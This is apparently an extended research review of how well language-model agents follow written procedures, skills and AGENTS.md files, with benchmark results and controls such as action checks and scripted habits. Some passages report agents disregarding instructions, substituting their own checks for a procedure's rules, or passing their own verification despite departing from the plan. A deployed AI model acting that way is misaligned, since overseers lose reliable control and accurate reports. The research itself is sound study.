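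Older models did worse with counterintuitive instructions. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), ChatGPT's step accuracy was over 20%, and often over 30%, with normal instructions, but fell to between 10% and 20% in most settings with counterintuitive ones.

### The desk lamp again

ALFWorld mostly matches what models have learned about homes, according to *EvoBelief* (2026), which finds that written rules help mainly by correcting details of particular actions, such as the need to stand at the open fridge to cool something. The lamp task is one of the few cases where a model's habit could plausibly conflict with the procedure, because "use a lamp to look at something" suggests picking up the lamp.

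Lost or ambiguous text probably did not cause the mistake that Ye and colleagues saw, because the options the model chose from included the explicit warning against taking the lamp.

It is harder to rule out that the model misread a condition. The option to take an object applies only if the right object is there, and the agent often finds the lamp while looking for the clock. The model may have wrongly applied this option to the lamp, even without a habit of picking up lamps. The game records could help distinguish misreading from habit. Misreading would be the better explanation if the agent took the lamp only when the clock was absent, while habit would be more likely if it also took the lamp when both were on the desk.

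The agent may also have meant to carry the lamp to the clock, which is a sensible way to look at something heavy. Its written thoughts before the mistake might show that it planned to do this, or that it believed it was already holding the clock.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could test these explanations with three versions of the procedure. They would first have to change the game so that the agent can win by bringing the lamp to the clock or the clock to the lamp. They would then run the agent without a procedure to find out which object it usually takes. Suppose it is the lamp. The versions would be:

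- **Agrees with the habit:** "Take the lamp to the clock, then turn the lamp on."
- **Opposes the habit:** "Take the clock to the lamp, then turn the lamp on."
- **Uses invented names:** "Take the velk to the dorn, then turn the dorn on."

In the third version, the room description and the commands would use the invented names too. All three texts would have the same number of tokens and steps and the same position in the prompt. The experiment would measure how often the agent takes the object named in the procedure.

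| Cause | Agrees | Opposes | Invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit outweighs the text | High | Low | High |
| The step is lost or unclear | High | Low | In between |
| The model misjudges the step | Lower | Lower by the same amount | Lower by the same amount |
| The model prefers its own route | High | Low | High |

A gap between the first two versions could mean that the habit overrode the text or that the agent never saw the instruction. An agent that never saw it would do what it usually does, which is right in the first version and wrong in the second. The invented names distinguish the two explanations.

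Suppose the agent uses the text with probability *r*, regardless of its content, and otherwise takes the lamp with probability *h*. With invented names it has no preference, so it guesses right half the time. The expected compliance is then

- agrees: r + (1 − r)h
- opposes: r + (1 − r)(1 − h)
- invented names: r + (1 − r)/2.

The third figure is halfway between the other two. If *r* is 0.7 and *h* is 0.9, compliance is 97% when the step agrees with the habit, 73% when it opposes the habit and 85% when it uses invented names. But if the agent always reads the text and abandons it only when it opposes a habit, compliance with invented names should stay near 97%. A lower rate in the opposing version alone would therefore indicate reversion, because the other two versions would show that the agent can find, understand and carry out a step of the same length and form. With 200 runs of each version,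 the standard error of the difference between 97% and 85% is about 2.8 points, so the two patterns would be easy to distinguish.

Even with invented names, a model can tell from the goal "look at the velk under the dorn" that the dorn is the tool, so a habit of picking up tools would still apply. Some runs should therefore have a neutral goal. The names themselves could also make the task easier or harder. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, ChatGPT did better with an invented language than with ordinary English more often than it did worse, perhaps because the invented language didn't activate unhelpful associations.

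Asking the agent afterwards what the procedure required would be a weaker test. Mouseli and Moayedi found that a model's answer about whether a file was locked only partly predicted what it did with the file.

Similar designs already exist for questions and documents. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) compares text that reinforces, adds to, contradicts or is unrelated to what the model knows. *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) keeps the task and the skill fixed and changes whether a retrieved passage supports or contradicts the skill. Neither design varies whether the skill itself agrees with the model's habits, which the lamp experiment needs to do.

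### When departing is good judgement

The experiment can't distinguish a blind habit from a sensible preference, because both lower compliance only when the procedure conflicts with what the agent would otherwise do. In the modified game, an agent that carries the lamp to the clock still wins. If the procedure is only advice, the agent loses nothing by departing from it this way and may save a few moves.

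Even a good procedure can't anticipate every situation. If an agent is looking for a clock that is in plain view, it doesn't need to list the likely places and check them in order, and an experienced person would skip that step. Jang and colleagues also accept that suspecting an error in the user's question is sometimes right, as it is with their own faulty maths problems. An agent that never questioned its instructions would try to follow mistaken ones, such as an instruction to shelve the television.

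To find out whether an agent is using judgement, we can compare how often it skips a step when the step is needless and when it matters:

S = P(skip | needless) − P(skip | needed).

An agent that always skips the search out of habit would score zero, while one that skips it only when the clock is in view would score close to 1. Researchers could also restart each run just before the skipped step and make the agent carry it out. If the agent then wins no more often and uses more moves, skipping was the better choice.

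This comparison can justify departing from a step only if the step is advice, because a binding step, such as the phone company's identity check, applies even when it looks unnecessary.

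## When does a procedure make an agent worse?

A procedure can make an agent worse in three ways. The agent may follow instructions that are wrong for the task, follow only part of a sound procedure, or do work that the task doesn't need. Following the procedure more closely would help an agent that has carried out only part of a sound one, but it would make a bad procedure more harmful and wouldn't reduce needless work. With recent models, needless work seems to be much more common than a wrong answer.

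An average gain can hide individual losses, as it did on 16 of the 84 tasks in an earlier version of SkillsBench. In *EconSkills* (2026), a matching skill raised an agent's success rate on web tasks from 41.0% to 49.3%. Of 300 pairs of runs, 46 succeeded only with the skill and 21 only without it. Some of those 21 losses are probably due to chance.

### Measuring the effect where the agent read a skill

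In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) gave 17 models short programming and maths problems. Each model attempted every problem twice, with and without a tool for searching a small library of skills. The skills covered standard techniques, such as binary search or checking an answer by substitution. When a model searched, the tool added the full text of the three best matches to its context.

Suppose *b* problems are rescued, meaning that the model solved them only with the search tool, and *c* are spoiled, meaning that it solved them only without the tool. Over all *n* problems, the effect is

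E_all = (b − c) / n.

The effect on the problems where the model retrieved a skill uses only those problems:

E_ret = (b_ret − c_ret) / n_ret.

If E_none is the same measure for the remaining problems, then

E_all = (n_ret / n) × E_ret + (n_none / n) × E_none.

Suppose a model attempts 80 problems and retrieves a skill on 32 of them, with 2 rescued and 7 spoiled. E_ret is (2 − 7)/32, or −15.625 points. On the other 48 problems, the net gain is 6, or 12.5 points. The overall effect is 0.4 × (−15.625) + 0.6 × 12.5 = +1.25 points. A developer who saw only this figure would think the skills had helped slightly, although the model did worse on the problems where it retrieved one. The gain on the other 48 problems can't come from the skills' text, because the model never saw it there.

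Comparing the problems where the model retrieved a skill with those where it didn't is even more misleading, because the model chooses when to search. Suppose that without the tool, the model in this example solves 28 of the 32 problems where it would have retrieved a skill and 24 of the other 48. With the tool, it solves 23 of the 32 (72%) and 30 of the 48 (62.5%). Retrieval then appears to raise the solve rate by more than nine points, but only because the model searched on easier problems.

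Cho and Park found that this comparison and the paired effect, E_ret, had opposite signs in 17 of 52 results on programming problems. In ten of them, retrieval looked helpful but E_ret was negative, and in the other seven, retrieval looked harmful but E_ret was positive. Some of the misleading gains come from comparisons with very few problems. On one sample, retrieval seemed to improve DeepSeek V3.2's score by 46 points, but the model had retrieved a skill on 78 of the 80 problems. The comparison group was the remaining two problems, and the model failed both.

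### Results by model

The table gives E_ret in percentage points for the 13 models that retrieved skills often enough on the programming tests. MBPP+ and HumanEval+ are sets of short programming problems, and A, B and C are different samples of 80 problems from MBPP+. A dash means the model retrieved a skill on fewer than ten problems.

| Model | MBPP+ A | MBPP+ B | MBPP+ C | HumanEval+ | Maths |
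|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −22.5 | −9.0 | −45.5 | −38.1 | – |
| Command R | −14.5 | −24.1 | −26.7 | 0.0 | −5.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −15.6 | −15.9 | −22.2 | −21.1 | −11.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −9.1 | −15.4 | −23.1 | −23.0 | −11.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | −5.5 | −3.4 | −8.2 | −1.4 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.8 | −6.0 | −8.5 | −30.1 | −9.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.5 | −9.2 | −1.6 | +5.7 | −20.0 |
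| GLM4-32B | 0.0 | −1.4 | −6.8 | −5.6 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.1 | +7.2 | −7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +2.5 | −2.1 | −3.8 | −7.7 | −6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +2.7 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +4.2 | −2.0 | +7.5 | +7.1 | −39.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | +7.0 | 0.0 | +3.7 | +15.5 | 0.0 |

A procedure lowered the score in 34 of the 52 programming results, raised it in 12 and left it unchanged in six. Many of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance, but the largest are not. Mistral Small, which lost 45.5 points, solved one problem only with the procedure and 31 only without it. Qwen3-235B's gain on HumanEval+ is also unlikely to be chance, since it solved 13 problems only with the procedure and two only without it.

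These models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Cho and Park turned off extended reasoning. The models could also often solve the problems unaided, using techniques they had very probably learned in training, so the skills could add little.

### When the search tool returns nothing

The skills' text may not have caused most of the drop in scores. Cho and Park repeated the MBPP+ test with two of the models that had the largest drops, changing what the search tool returned. The table gives the effect in points.

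| What the search returned | DeepSeek, skill retrieved | DeepSeek, all problems | Gemini, skill retrieved | Gemini, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The normal skills | −15.9 | −15.8 | −17.9 | −17.9 |
| Nothing | – | −10.0 | – | −15.4 |
| Uninformative filler | −10.2 | −10.8 | −5.0 | −7.1 |
| Irrelevant skills | −15.1 | −15.4 | −15.4 | −17.9 |
| Corrupted skills | −9.1 | −9.6 | −17.2 | −17.5 |

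A search tool that returned nothing still lowered DeepSeek's score by 10.0 points and Gemini's by 15.4, most of the drop they showed with real skills. DeepSeek did better with corrupted skills than with normal ones. The normal runs used three samples of problems while the other conditions reused one sample, so small differences between conditions mean little.

The maths results also suggest that the search tool itself lowered scores. Llama 3.3 70B lost 39.4 points where it retrieved a skill and, by the identity above, about 44 points where it didn't. Qwen2.5-7B never retrieved a skill on the maths problems, yet its score fell by 65.8 points when it had the tool, possibly because it wrote faulty search requests instead of answers.

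Cho and Park also had GPT-5.5 label how DeepSeek and Gemini had used the skills in the 85 runs where retrieval made the result worse. It labelled 58 runs as ignoring the skill, ten as following it appropriately, eight as misapplying it, eight as format failures and one as unclear. People then labelled a sample of 50 of these runs and reached a majority label for 42, but GPT-5.5's label matched theirs in only 22. The 68% rate of ignored skills is therefore unreliable.

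People and GPT-5.5 agreed more often (84%) on whether the model had used the skill's content at all, and both classed about 10% of the sample as appropriate use. This suggests that few of these failures came from the model properly following a skill that misled it.

### Following the wrong instructions

In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where a skill's text misled an agent. They used tasks from SkillsBench and from *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, 2026), a set of software tasks in real code repositories. For each of the benchmarks' own skills, they also collected up to five similar ones from public skill-sharing sites. Claude Opus 4.6 then attempted the tasks with different skills or none.

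The researchers treated a failed run as a candidate if the agent had passed the same task with no skill or with a different skill. They compared the records of the two runs with the skill's text and the test results, and kept the 125 of 315 candidates in which the skill seemed to explain the failure.

| How the skill misled the agent | Failures |
|---|---|
| It did a required part of the task incorrectly | 46 |
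| It left out a required part | 36 |
| It put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| It used a software environment that didn't match the test's | 13 |
| It spent too long on the prescribed steps to finish | 4 |
| It misjudged whether the skill applied | 2 |

In one case, the agent had to write a program that answers questions from a set of documents, with adjustable settings for both the document search and the language model. The skill was on the right subject, but its example included settings only for the search. The agent treated the example as a full list of requirements and left out the model setting, so it failed the test. With a different setup, the same agent included the setting and passed.

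Dong and colleagues recommend that people writing procedures clearly separate a task's requirements from examples and defaults. The text itself needed correcting here, so making the agent more obedient would not have helped.

The researchers went looking for these failures, so the counts don't measure how often skills do harm. The agent had passed without any skill in only 38 of the 125 cases. In the other 87, it had passed with a different skill, which may have enabled it to do a task it would otherwise have failed. Chance also produces such pairs. An agent that passes a task half the time will fail with the skill and pass in the comparison run a quarter of the time, even if the skills make no difference. Reading the records helps to exclude these cases but probably doesn't catch all of them.

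In *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents*, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of how often a plausible but unsuitable skill does harm. They gave GPT-5.6 Terra 199 questions in mathematics, logic and medical calculation. It answered 81.4% correctly with no skill, 83.4% with the intended skill and 78.4% with the skill most similar to the intended one.

The unsuitable skill turned 12 correct answers wrong, but only six of them were still worse when the researchers repeated the runs. The success rates imply that it also corrected six wrong answers. In 169 cases, it raised the cost without changing whether the answer was correct. Even the intended skill did the same in 142 cases.

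Deliberately bad skills also did limited damage in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026). On 30 AppWorld tasks, an agent succeeded 23% of the time without skills, 40% with useful ones and 20% with harmful ones covering the same kinds of work. The three-point drop between no skills and harmful ones is too small to mean much on so few tasks.

### Outdated procedures that did no harm

A procedure can also become wrong because the task has changed. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (Cao, 2026) tested this with the small model Qwen3-8B. The procedure for buying several products as cheaply as possible was to find the lowest price in each category and add them up. In one task, the cheapest almonds and the cheapest rice crackers cost $4 each, $8 together, but a $6 packet of almonds and a $6 packet of crackers came with a $5 discount, for a total of $7. The model chose the $7 pair with every version of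 the procedure.

None of the mistakes that Cao predicted occurred in 32 runs, but following the procedure literally would have given a wrong total in only 11 of them, according to the published designs. Of the other runs, eight had no procedure, and some used a version that suited the task or a task on which the old method still worked. Even if the 11 runs were independent, an error rate of 24% would produce no errors in them about one time in 20 (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05).

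The test was also easy. The model gave a single answer to a short question, and the prompt included every price and discount. An agent on a real website might stop at the lowest price in each category and never open the page that mentions the discount.

In an earlier trial, the model overpaid with two versions of the procedure, reaching a total of $36.80 instead of $20.00, but got the right answer with no procedure. Its mistake was choosing the more expensive almonds, which neither version recommends. The model wasn't following outdated advice, though the extra text may have distracted it.

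### Following half of a good procedure

A sound procedure may do harm if the agent starts the prescribed method but doesn't finish it. Agents often follow procedures only in part. Even the most compliant agents that Han and colleagues tested missed more than a third of the weighted requirements in skills they had opened.

A procedure can also make a weaker agent worse by leaving out steps that the agent doesn't know to take. *Skill Transfer* (2026) tested smaller models with skills written for the stronger GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 mini's success rate fell from 48.0% to 39.5% on the SpreadsheetBench benchmark, and GPT-4.1 mini's fell from 17.1% to 8.6% on OfficeQA. The paper attributes these drops to the skills omitting steps that GPT-5.4 took without being told.

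The remedy in this case is to add more detail to the procedure. On SpreadsheetBench, GPT-4.1 mini scored 15.5% with no skill, 25.5% with the original skill and 48.5% with a version adapted to fill the gaps. The stronger model, GPT-5.4, also scored higher with the additions. It scored 67.5% with the original skill, and 76.5% and 81.3% with the versions adapted for the two smaller models.

It can be hard to tell from a failed run alone whether the procedure was bad or the agent followed only part of it. Developers can check by carrying out the steps the agent skipped. If the result is then correct, the procedure was sound but the agent didn't complete it. If the result is still wrong, the procedure's text needs changing.

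### Extra work and AGENTS.md files

Programmers often give coding agents a file called AGENTS.md, which the harness loads at the start of every task. It usually describes the project and gives instructions, such as how to run the tests. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested these files on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects. Each agent worked with no file, with a file generated by a model, and with the file the project's developers wrote. The table gives success rates and the average cost per task.

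| Model | Success, no file | Success, generated | Success, developers' | Cost, no file | Cost, generated | Cost, developers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

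On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the generated files lowered it by about two, but either change could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of file, about four percentage points, is statistically significant. Gloaguen and colleagues report it as a relative difference of 7%. The effect on cost is much clearer. Generated files raised it by an average of 23% and developers' files by about 19%.

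The agents spent more because they followed the files, running more tests and reading more of the code. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

Longer files didn't lead to noticeably higher costs or lower success, so the work a file prompts seems to matter more than its length. For example, removing the section on testing from the generated files cut GPT-5.2's average cost from $0.47 to $0.37, and the model solved only two fewer tasks. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in 182 successful runs where a skill had greatly increased the cost. Unnecessary steps, most often repeated testing and checking, were the main cause in 114 of these runs, and extra text was the main cause in 46.

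Much of the information in generated files was also elsewhere in the project. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the other documentation, generated files raised success by an average of 2.7% for the three agents they tested. They recommend that people include only requirements that the agent can't find in existing documentation, such as an unusual coding convention.

A single useful line can save an agent work. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 on tasks from three projects. One project's context file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file in its prompt, Claude ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and finished in about 34 minutes instead of 45. This result comes from only five tasks, and GPT-5.5 didn't get any faster.

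Khatri found no measurable effect on correctness for either model, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate one. With 17 tasks, it would have detected a true difference of 30 points only 57% of the time.

### Loading a skill only where it has helped

Guo and colleagues also tested a way to avoid loading skills that add only cost. They ran GPT-5.6 Terra with and without each of 20 skills on 12 practice questions per skill. For a new question, their system finds up to five similar practice questions for the same skill. Each has a similarity weight *w* and a value *y*, which is 1 if the skill rescued the answer, 0 if it spoiled it and ½ if it made no difference. The system then calculates

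p = (0.5 + Σwy) / (1 + Σw)

and loads the skill only if *p* is above 0.5. One rescued question with a weight of 0.4 gives 0.9/1.4, or about 0.64, so the system loads the skill. If there is also a spoiled question with the same weight, *p* falls to 0.9/1.8, or exactly 0.5, and the system leaves the skill out.

On 160 new questions, this rule raised success from 81.9% with no skills to 91.3%. The model reached the same rate when it decided for itself after reading each skill, but it loaded the skill for 98.8% of questions, compared with 26.3% under the rule. The rule cut average tokens per answer from 1,812 to 1,189, not counting the practice runs.

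The runs without the skill are essential to this method because results with the skill alone make it look more useful than it is. On the 240 practice questions, the model was right 227 times with the skill, but it was also right without the skill on 204 of those questions. When Guo and colleagues recorded only the results with the skill, the system loaded it for 99.4% of new questions.

This rule is suitable only for procedures that are advice, not for binding ones.

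## What makes an agent keep to the procedure?

Developers can reword a procedure, show the model one part at a time, check each action before it runs, or replace the model's reasoning with a script. Each of these remedies leaves the model less freedom than the one before. The first two help some models but would not reliably prevent the desk-lamp mistake, whereas checking which object the agent is about to take would. Developers can also train the model, which works without restricting its actions.

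### Clearer wording

Ye and colleagues raised GPT-4's share of correct runs from 84% to 98% by rewording a telephone company's procedure, which a language model had drafted. Each figure comes from 100 runs, so the gain is more than three standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. But they tested only one procedure on one model, with all their edits applied together.

One of the edited conditions comes just after a function that checks the customer's "connection status":

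| Draft | Edited version |
|---|---|
| If the line is operational, guide the customer through troubleshooting | If the connection status is "operational", guide the customer through troubleshooting |

The new condition names the result that the agent has just received. Ye and colleagues give three rules for authors:

- Make sure that every branch is complete. Even the edited procedure covers only accounts that are active or that are inactive because of unpaid bills. An agent at a real company would have no instructions for an account suspended for another reason.
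- Avoid conditions joined by "and" or "or".
- Match each instruction to the description of the function that carries it out.

Their own lamp procedure breaks the rule about joined conditions. One option applies if the lamp is there but the object isn't, and another applies if the object is missing "or nothing happens". They report no test of a simpler version. A simpler version might not have been enough, since GPT-4 took the lamp despite a plain warning.

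In tests on banking rules, Yu and colleagues raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 70.4% to 86.4% by rewriting the official text as pseudocode with a method for each check. They also tested each change on its own. The official content in a code layout scored 84.8%, and the new content in ordinary prose scored 88.0%, so either change was enough for this model. Adding the methods to the end of the official text gave 76.8%, an increase that could be chance. The organisation of the text therefore seems to have mattered more than the extra information.

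The code layout didn't help every model. It lowered the small Qwen2.5-7B's score from 65.6% to 52.8%, although the layout's Chinese headings may have caused part of that drop. With English headings, the score dropped by 5.6 points, which could be due to chance.

Even a direct instruction may not stop a model from answering from memory. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) asked agents where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public Python projects. The agents could list folders and read files. An answer counted as grounded if every name, file path and number in it had appeared in a tool's output.

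Researchers tested Qwen3.5-397B with an ordinary prompt and with an instruction to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse. With the instruction, the share of answers that were both correct and grounded rose from zero to 0.3%, and the share that were correct but ungrounded rose from 49.7% to 59.4%.

Across the three models tested, accuracy with the ordinary prompt fell from 52% on the most popular projects to 24% on the least popular. We would expect this if the models were relying on memory, though the projects may also differ in size and complexity.

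### Showing one part at a time

In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu and colleagues also tested a system that shows the model only the part of the procedure it is working on. An ordinary program, called a compiler, first converts the benchmark's machine-readable rules into pseudocode. Each service becomes a short function, and each condition becomes a subroutine with the rule, a way to check it and a result to return. For a credit card application, the agent goes through these steps:

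1. It collects the customer's username, assets and income.
2. It calls the subroutine that checks whether the username exists.
3. It looks up the username and returns the result, with an excerpt from the tool's output as evidence.
4. It refuses the application if the check failed, and otherwise submits it.

A second program, the runtime, keeps track of the agent's place in the procedure. When the agent calls a subroutine, the runtime hides the main function and shows the subroutine. When the agent returns a result, the runtime brings back the main function at the next line. The agent sees about 570 characters of the procedure at a time instead of about 10,000.

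Yu and colleagues' runtime doesn't remove any tools, so the model can still skip a check, although the log records the omission. Any gain from the runtime must therefore come from something other than a shorter list of tools. This makes the results useful for interpreting SOP-Agent, which shortens the text and the list of functions together.

The table gives success rates on the 125 banking tasks. The first two columns are the baselines, in which the model sees the whole procedure throughout.

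| Model | Official text | Whole pseudocode | Current part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81.6% | 81.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.2% | 86.4% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved mainly at refusing forbidden requests. It refused 68.6% of them with the official text, 93.0% with the whole pseudocode and 100% with only the current part. Its success at carrying out permitted requests hardly changed.

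The stronger models' gains from the runtime were small on the banking tasks but persisted across the benchmark's seven domains. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 58 tasks only with the runtime and 19 only with the whole pseudocode. For Qwen3.7-Plus, the figures were 75 and 31. The small Qwen2.5-7B, tested on six of the domains, did worse with the runtime, passing 59 tasks only with it and 237 only with the whole pseudocode.

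Much of the benefit of showing the model only the current part of the pseudocode came from pointing out that part, rather than from hiding the rest. On 819 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 88.2% with the whole pseudocode, 91.0% when the runtime put the current part above the whole program, and 92.9% when the runtime showed only the current part.

Yu and colleagues asked four models, including the two weakest, about their position in the procedure, and all four scored between 91% and 99%, so the weak models didn't fail because they were unable to work out where they were. But when nobody asked, the two weakest kept making calls after completing the requested service, and did so more often with the runtime than with the whole text. Giving Qwen2.5-7B the rest of the program back didn't help either, and it scored 55.2%. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a model keeps track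 of its own progress before using the runtime.

Even a strong model can replace the procedure's checks with its own. On hotel tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash refused forbidden requests more reliably with the runtime (96.0% against 87.3%), but its success rate on permitted ones was 7.3 percentage points lower. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model substitutes other checks because the hotel rules look easy to infer.

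*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) divides a procedure by the kind of work the agent is doing. The agent uses engineering software to simulate structures, such as a shell under load. For each step of an approved plan, it moves between generating the operations, verifying them and refining them. Each state has its own skill file, which the agent reads when it enters that state.

The agent asks to change state, and the harness checks that the move is allowed. When the agent enters any of the three states, the harness normally discards the old conversation and builds a new context from the current step of the plan and a summary of the simulation model so far. Earlier work stays in files that the agent can open. Each new context started at about 11,000 tokens and stayed below 55,000, even in a run with 1,144 model calls.

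Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 10% of the reference answer in 16 of 18 runs, with 27 corrections from the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which acted as a human engineer. Lei and colleagues ran no version without the state-by-state files, so we can't tell how much the files contributed. In four cases, the agent's work departed from the plan but still passed the agent's own verification, so a fresh context and a short skill file don't guarantee compliance.

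For the lamp task, showing less would add little, because SOP-Agent already showed GPT-4 only the current options.

### Checking an action before it runs

*Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025) separates choosing an action from executing it in a customer-service agent for the online retailer Flipkart. One model reads the procedure and the record so far and names the next step. A search program then matches that name to the closest entry in a fixed list of actions, so the agent can't call a function that doesn't exist. A second model fills in the arguments, and a third checks that the customer has supplied the right kind of information, such as a valid product listing number. If the agent repeats an action more than twice, the system ends the conversation.

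Kulkarni tested the design on three procedures with 220 artificial conversations. GPT-4o-mini chose the correct next step 97.8% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 56.5%. When the step was correct, both models filled in the arguments correctly at least 98% of the time. The design therefore depends on a model that can choose the right step, but the test did not include a single-model agent for comparison. The matching can also cause errors, because it turns even a badly named step into some real action.

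Ordinary code can check the arguments as well. Elkoussy and Perez write rules about the order and content of tool calls in a form of temporal logic, a notation for what must happen before or after something else. For example,

G(search → F cite)

means that the agent must eventually follow every search with a citation. G stands for "always" and F for "eventually". A similar rule for the lamp task would be

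G(take(x) → x = target),

where the target is the object that the agent has to examine. Before a tool call runs, the harness adds it to the record and checks whether it would break a rule.

The researchers compared two responses to a violation. With *block-and-warn*, the harness rejects the call and explains why, but lets the same call through if the agent repeats it. With *soft-block*, the harness ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives average compliance on artificial procedures built from simple arithmetic tools.

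| Model | No checks | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models. The average gain across all seven was about nine points. The share of correct answers rose by only about two points. Soft-block gave the lowest compliance for three models (four, according to the paper's text), because ending a run leaves the agent no chance to recover.

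Both kinds of check miss some violations. A rule that something must happen eventually can't be broken until the run ends, so the harness can't use it to block a call. A firm rule about order is easier to enforce. For example, the phone company's software could block account opening until the identity check has succeeded, regardless of the model's reasoning.

Strands Agents, a toolkit from Amazon Web Services, offers a similar mechanism. Its *Lesson 7* explains that a check can let an action proceed, send the model feedback so that it tries again, or pause for a human. Strands Agents reports that in a test by one of its developers, agents with these checks passed all 600 runs, compared with 82.5% for agents with simple instructions in the prompt and 80.8% for agents that followed a fixed graph of steps.

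However, simple instructions are a weak baseline. According to the blogger samfoy, detailed written procedures scored 99.8% in the same test, which would be a single failure in 600 runs. The checks' main advantage here was that they used 66% fewer input tokens than the detailed procedures.

The different controls would have different effects if the agent tried to take the desk lamp:

| Control | Would it stop `take(lamp)`? |
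|---|---|
| A list of allowed functions, as in SOP-Agent | No, because `take` is on the list |
| A separate model that fills in the argument | Only if that model chooses the clock |
| A rule that the clock must be in view before `take` | Only when the clock is somewhere else |
| A rule that the agent must hold the clock before `use` | No, it would only stop the agent from turning on the lamp later |
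| A rule that the argument of `take` must be the clock | Yes |

The argument rule would have to block every attempt at the call, since block-and-warn would let a second attempt through. It would also have to run before SOP-Agent's navigator moves to the next step, or the agent would look for the lamp without holding anything. The software also has to identify the target, which is simple in ALFWorld, where the task names the object, but harder when a customer describes a problem in their own words.

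### Scripts in place of reasoning

A script takes the choice of steps away from the model. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that agents turn procedures they repeat often into scripts, called habits. The system looks for recurring steps in past runs and writes a script for them. It also writes a guard, which checks whether the script can handle a new request. If it can't, the reasoning model handles the request as before.

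Four models answered 42 questions that require a database query, three times each. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the same query all three times for 26 questions, and the other three models did so for 11 to 13. In a separate test with 456 requests, the scripted system chose the same script and details on all five repeats of every request.

The comparison understates the models' reliability, because two differently written queries can give the same correct answer. The models answered between 76% and 86% of the questions correctly on all three attempts.

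Scripts also saved 14% to 56% of the tokens per request, depending on the model they replaced. Writing a script uses tokens too, so each script had to be reused 7 to 53 times before it saved any overall.

A mistake by the guard, a small language model, is likely to go undetected. In one case, a user wanted the number of resolved "product-category support tickets". The guard chose the right script but filled in the category as "product-category" instead of "product". The query ran normally and returned 0, when the correct answer was 19.

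Such errors affected one of the 39 reworded questions that the guard accepted, and 13 of the 50 it accepted from a set of questions designed to be confusing. In nine of those 13, the script was right but a detail was wrong.

The proposed system's main test for new scripts would have missed 11 of the 13 errors because it compares the sequence of tool calls with earlier runs but doesn't check the values of the arguments. SOP-Agent's filter doesn't check them either. Weber and Taneja note that an agent can repeat a mistake as reliably as a correct action.

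Choosing the script in one model call and filling in the details in another reduced the errors, raising accuracy from 88.8% to 95.2%, and cut the cost by more than half. This result is better evidence for Kulkarni's separation of the two jobs than Kulkarni's own test.

With more scripts, the guard began accepting questions that no script could answer, but only when it had at least 20 scripts and one of them was similar to the question. It wrongly accepted 18.8% of such questions. A script that passes every test when it is new can therefore become unsafe when someone adds others.

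### Training the model

Elkoussy and Perez also used their rules to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to follow procedures in general. If each rule has a weight *w*, the compliance score is

C = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

This score made up half of the training reward. The rest depended on whether the answer was correct and how closely the tool calls matched those in a correct run. After training on 300 short tasks, the model's compliance on the full benchmark rose from 0.562 to 0.775, and its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. It also used about nine tool calls per task, down from 50.

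The improvement carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Correct answers rose from 23.1% to 61.5% on tasks with new tool names, and from 7.7% to 46.2% on two kinds of procedure left out of training. The model still failed every task that combined nested loops with branches.

The training taught the model to carry out steps in order, but it didn't test whether the model would follow a step that conflicts with its habits, because the tools had names like `tool_a` and the model had no habitual way of using them. Elkoussy and Perez note that the method may be less effective on larger models, which can recall more from memory.

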